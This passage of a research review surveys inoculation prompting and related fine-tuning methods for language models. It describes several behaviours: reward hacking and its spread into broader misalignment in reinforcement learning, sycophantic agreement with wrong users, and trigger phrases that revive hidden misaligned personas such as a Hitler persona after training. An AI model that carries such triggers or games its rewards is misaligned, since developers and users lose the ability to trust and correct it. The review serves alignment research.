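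Adapters help with behaviour that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training data contained French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model could not produce such answers on request, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With adapters, it learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. Adapters also prevented a model from learning hate speech that it had refused to write under an inoculation prompt.

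Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompting did. More elaborate versions kept more and suppressed less. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any advantage over prompts is uncertain. But the cipher result fits the explanation by surprise, in which training needs some temporary source of the trait that doesn't have to be a description in words.

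### The behaviour can come back

Inoculation ties a behaviour to a description but doesn't remove the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models with system prompts about writing code. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a system prompt can trigger misaligned answers even if it doesn't request them. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same system prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

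Their most extreme case used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions demanded the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained models said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. With "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training prompts, nine of ten models almost never called themselves Hitler in normal use. When the test prompt included the same sentence, they did so nearly every time, so inoculation made the behaviour more reliable on request.

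Related sentences also triggered the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but brought out the name in up to 90% of answers from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids the behaviour, triggered it at a substantial rate. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar sentences revived it. Leakage to related phrases therefore depends heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording, and a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts will miss it.

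Dymkiewicz and colleagues offer two partial remedies. One replaces some of the faulty answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. This made the trait less common under that prompt, roughly in line with the share of faulty answers that remained, as the formula for the ideal policy predicts. The other trains the model to misbehave only if the prompt also contains a password, which the developer can strip from users' messages.

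### Labels that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use an invented word as the label. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only its embeddings, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The model has to answer questions such as which of two texts shows more of the trait that the new word names. The token is then the whole inoculation prompt, and half of the training data consists of clean examples. The developer deletes the token before release, and users cannot produce it by typing any text.

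After Qwen was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, including the English description of the trait in the prompt made 32% of its answers misaligned with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with inoculation using the invented word. Africa and Holmes also tested whether the word needed a meaning, using the untrained token in the table, which kept the embeddings of "thing" throughout training. All four versions used the same inoculation data, and the table's figures are averages over three models and two topics, sports and finance.

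| Label in training | Danger score with no label (0 to 1) | Misaligned answers when a user types the English description |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English description, with extra training on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token, untrained | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Giving the token a meaning lowered the danger score only from 0.152 to 0.129, and the ranges over repeated runs overlapped in three of the six cases. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a meaningless string is useless. The clean examples probably explain the difference, because they let a model learn by contrast which trait belongs to the prompt, as Quark's models did with symbols that started without a meaning. A model trained without clean examples can rely only on the prompt's meaning.

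Meaning mattered more in the security test, where typing "thing" brought the trait back on Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the untrained token did. In the sports and finance tests, no typed text came close to matching the trained token's effect on the model's internal state, though an automated search with access to the weights found odd strings that partly revived the trait on two of the three models. Restoring the deleted token also revived the trait, so this method too hides the behaviour.

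The invented word had other drawbacks. One model, OLMo, kept the wanted trait in only 15–49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. The invented word also failed on harassment and sycophancy. When users proposed wrong answers to divisor problems, Qwen agreed 29.8% of the time with no inoculation, 27.4% with the invented word and 17.7% with stratified inoculation.

Inoculation may be poorly suited to sycophancy in general. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that the model has to reject the false claim and give the right answer, not just avoid agreeing. Inoculated models rarely did so on a version of the divisor problems designed to rule out shortcuts.

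### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, models learn to imitate fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that asks for cheating can also make it cheat more during training, as Riché and colleagues note. Dubiński and colleagues describe a variant called *recontextualization* that avoids this. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on them under a prompt that permits it.

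Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's production reinforcement learning. Emergent misalignment here means the spread of reward hacking into other misconduct, so a model can show less of it while still hacking. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong, Engels and Nanda, who found that inoculation only partly protects against the hacking itself.

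According to *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, general inoculation prompts seem to work well when the policy trains on its own answers, while imitation seems to need prompts that describe the specific misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training a policy on its own answers also makes the training prompt a weaker trigger for misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that requested wrong answers. When they used the same prompt at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on GPT-4.1's own answers also stopped similar and opposite prompts from triggering misalignment. Using self-written answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

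Including the reasoning behind each wrong answer helped DeepSeek too, perhaps because the reasoning often includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same answers. All of these experiments used imitation, which only approximates reinforcement learning.

### Naming the judge instead of the fault

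Inoculation requires the developer to describe the fault. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead describe the judge, by labelling each training prompt with the kind of evaluation that the answer received or was written to satisfy. After training, the prompt names a stricter or fairer judge than any used in training, and the model has to work out what that judge would want.

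In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on political texts written from four slanted perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and each prompt named the perspective. At test time, the prompt instead used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. A language-model judge then checked whether the model treated opposite sides of an issue alike.

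| Training | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Slanted texts, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted texts, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted texts, correct labels | 64.8% |

The shuffled labels show that the labels had to match the texts, and that extra text in the prompt was not enough. But even correct labels undid a little less than half of the damage from the slanted data, and leaving the model untrained gave better results. The judge also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

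The second experiment used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to check a user's answers to one-digit additions. The label gave the judge's suggestibility, s, which set the basic reward:

| | Policy agrees | Policy disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is higher | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the reward for agreeing with a wrong user, s, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values were spread evenly, s averaged 1, the same as the reward for correcting the user, so a policy without access to s could not raise its average reward by correcting users. The test label set s to 0.

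Accuracy averaged 73.8% with correct labels, 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled labels. Training with correct labels worked in six of nine runs and left the model as sycophantic as before in the other three. The test was easier than it looks because the reward already favoured correcting a wrong user whenever s was below 1, so the strict label extended a pattern that was present in training. The political experiment is closer to the real problem, in which no available judge rewards the right behaviour.

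Harris and colleagues call both experiments proofs of concept. They used small, artificial tasks and did not compare the method with inoculation prompting.
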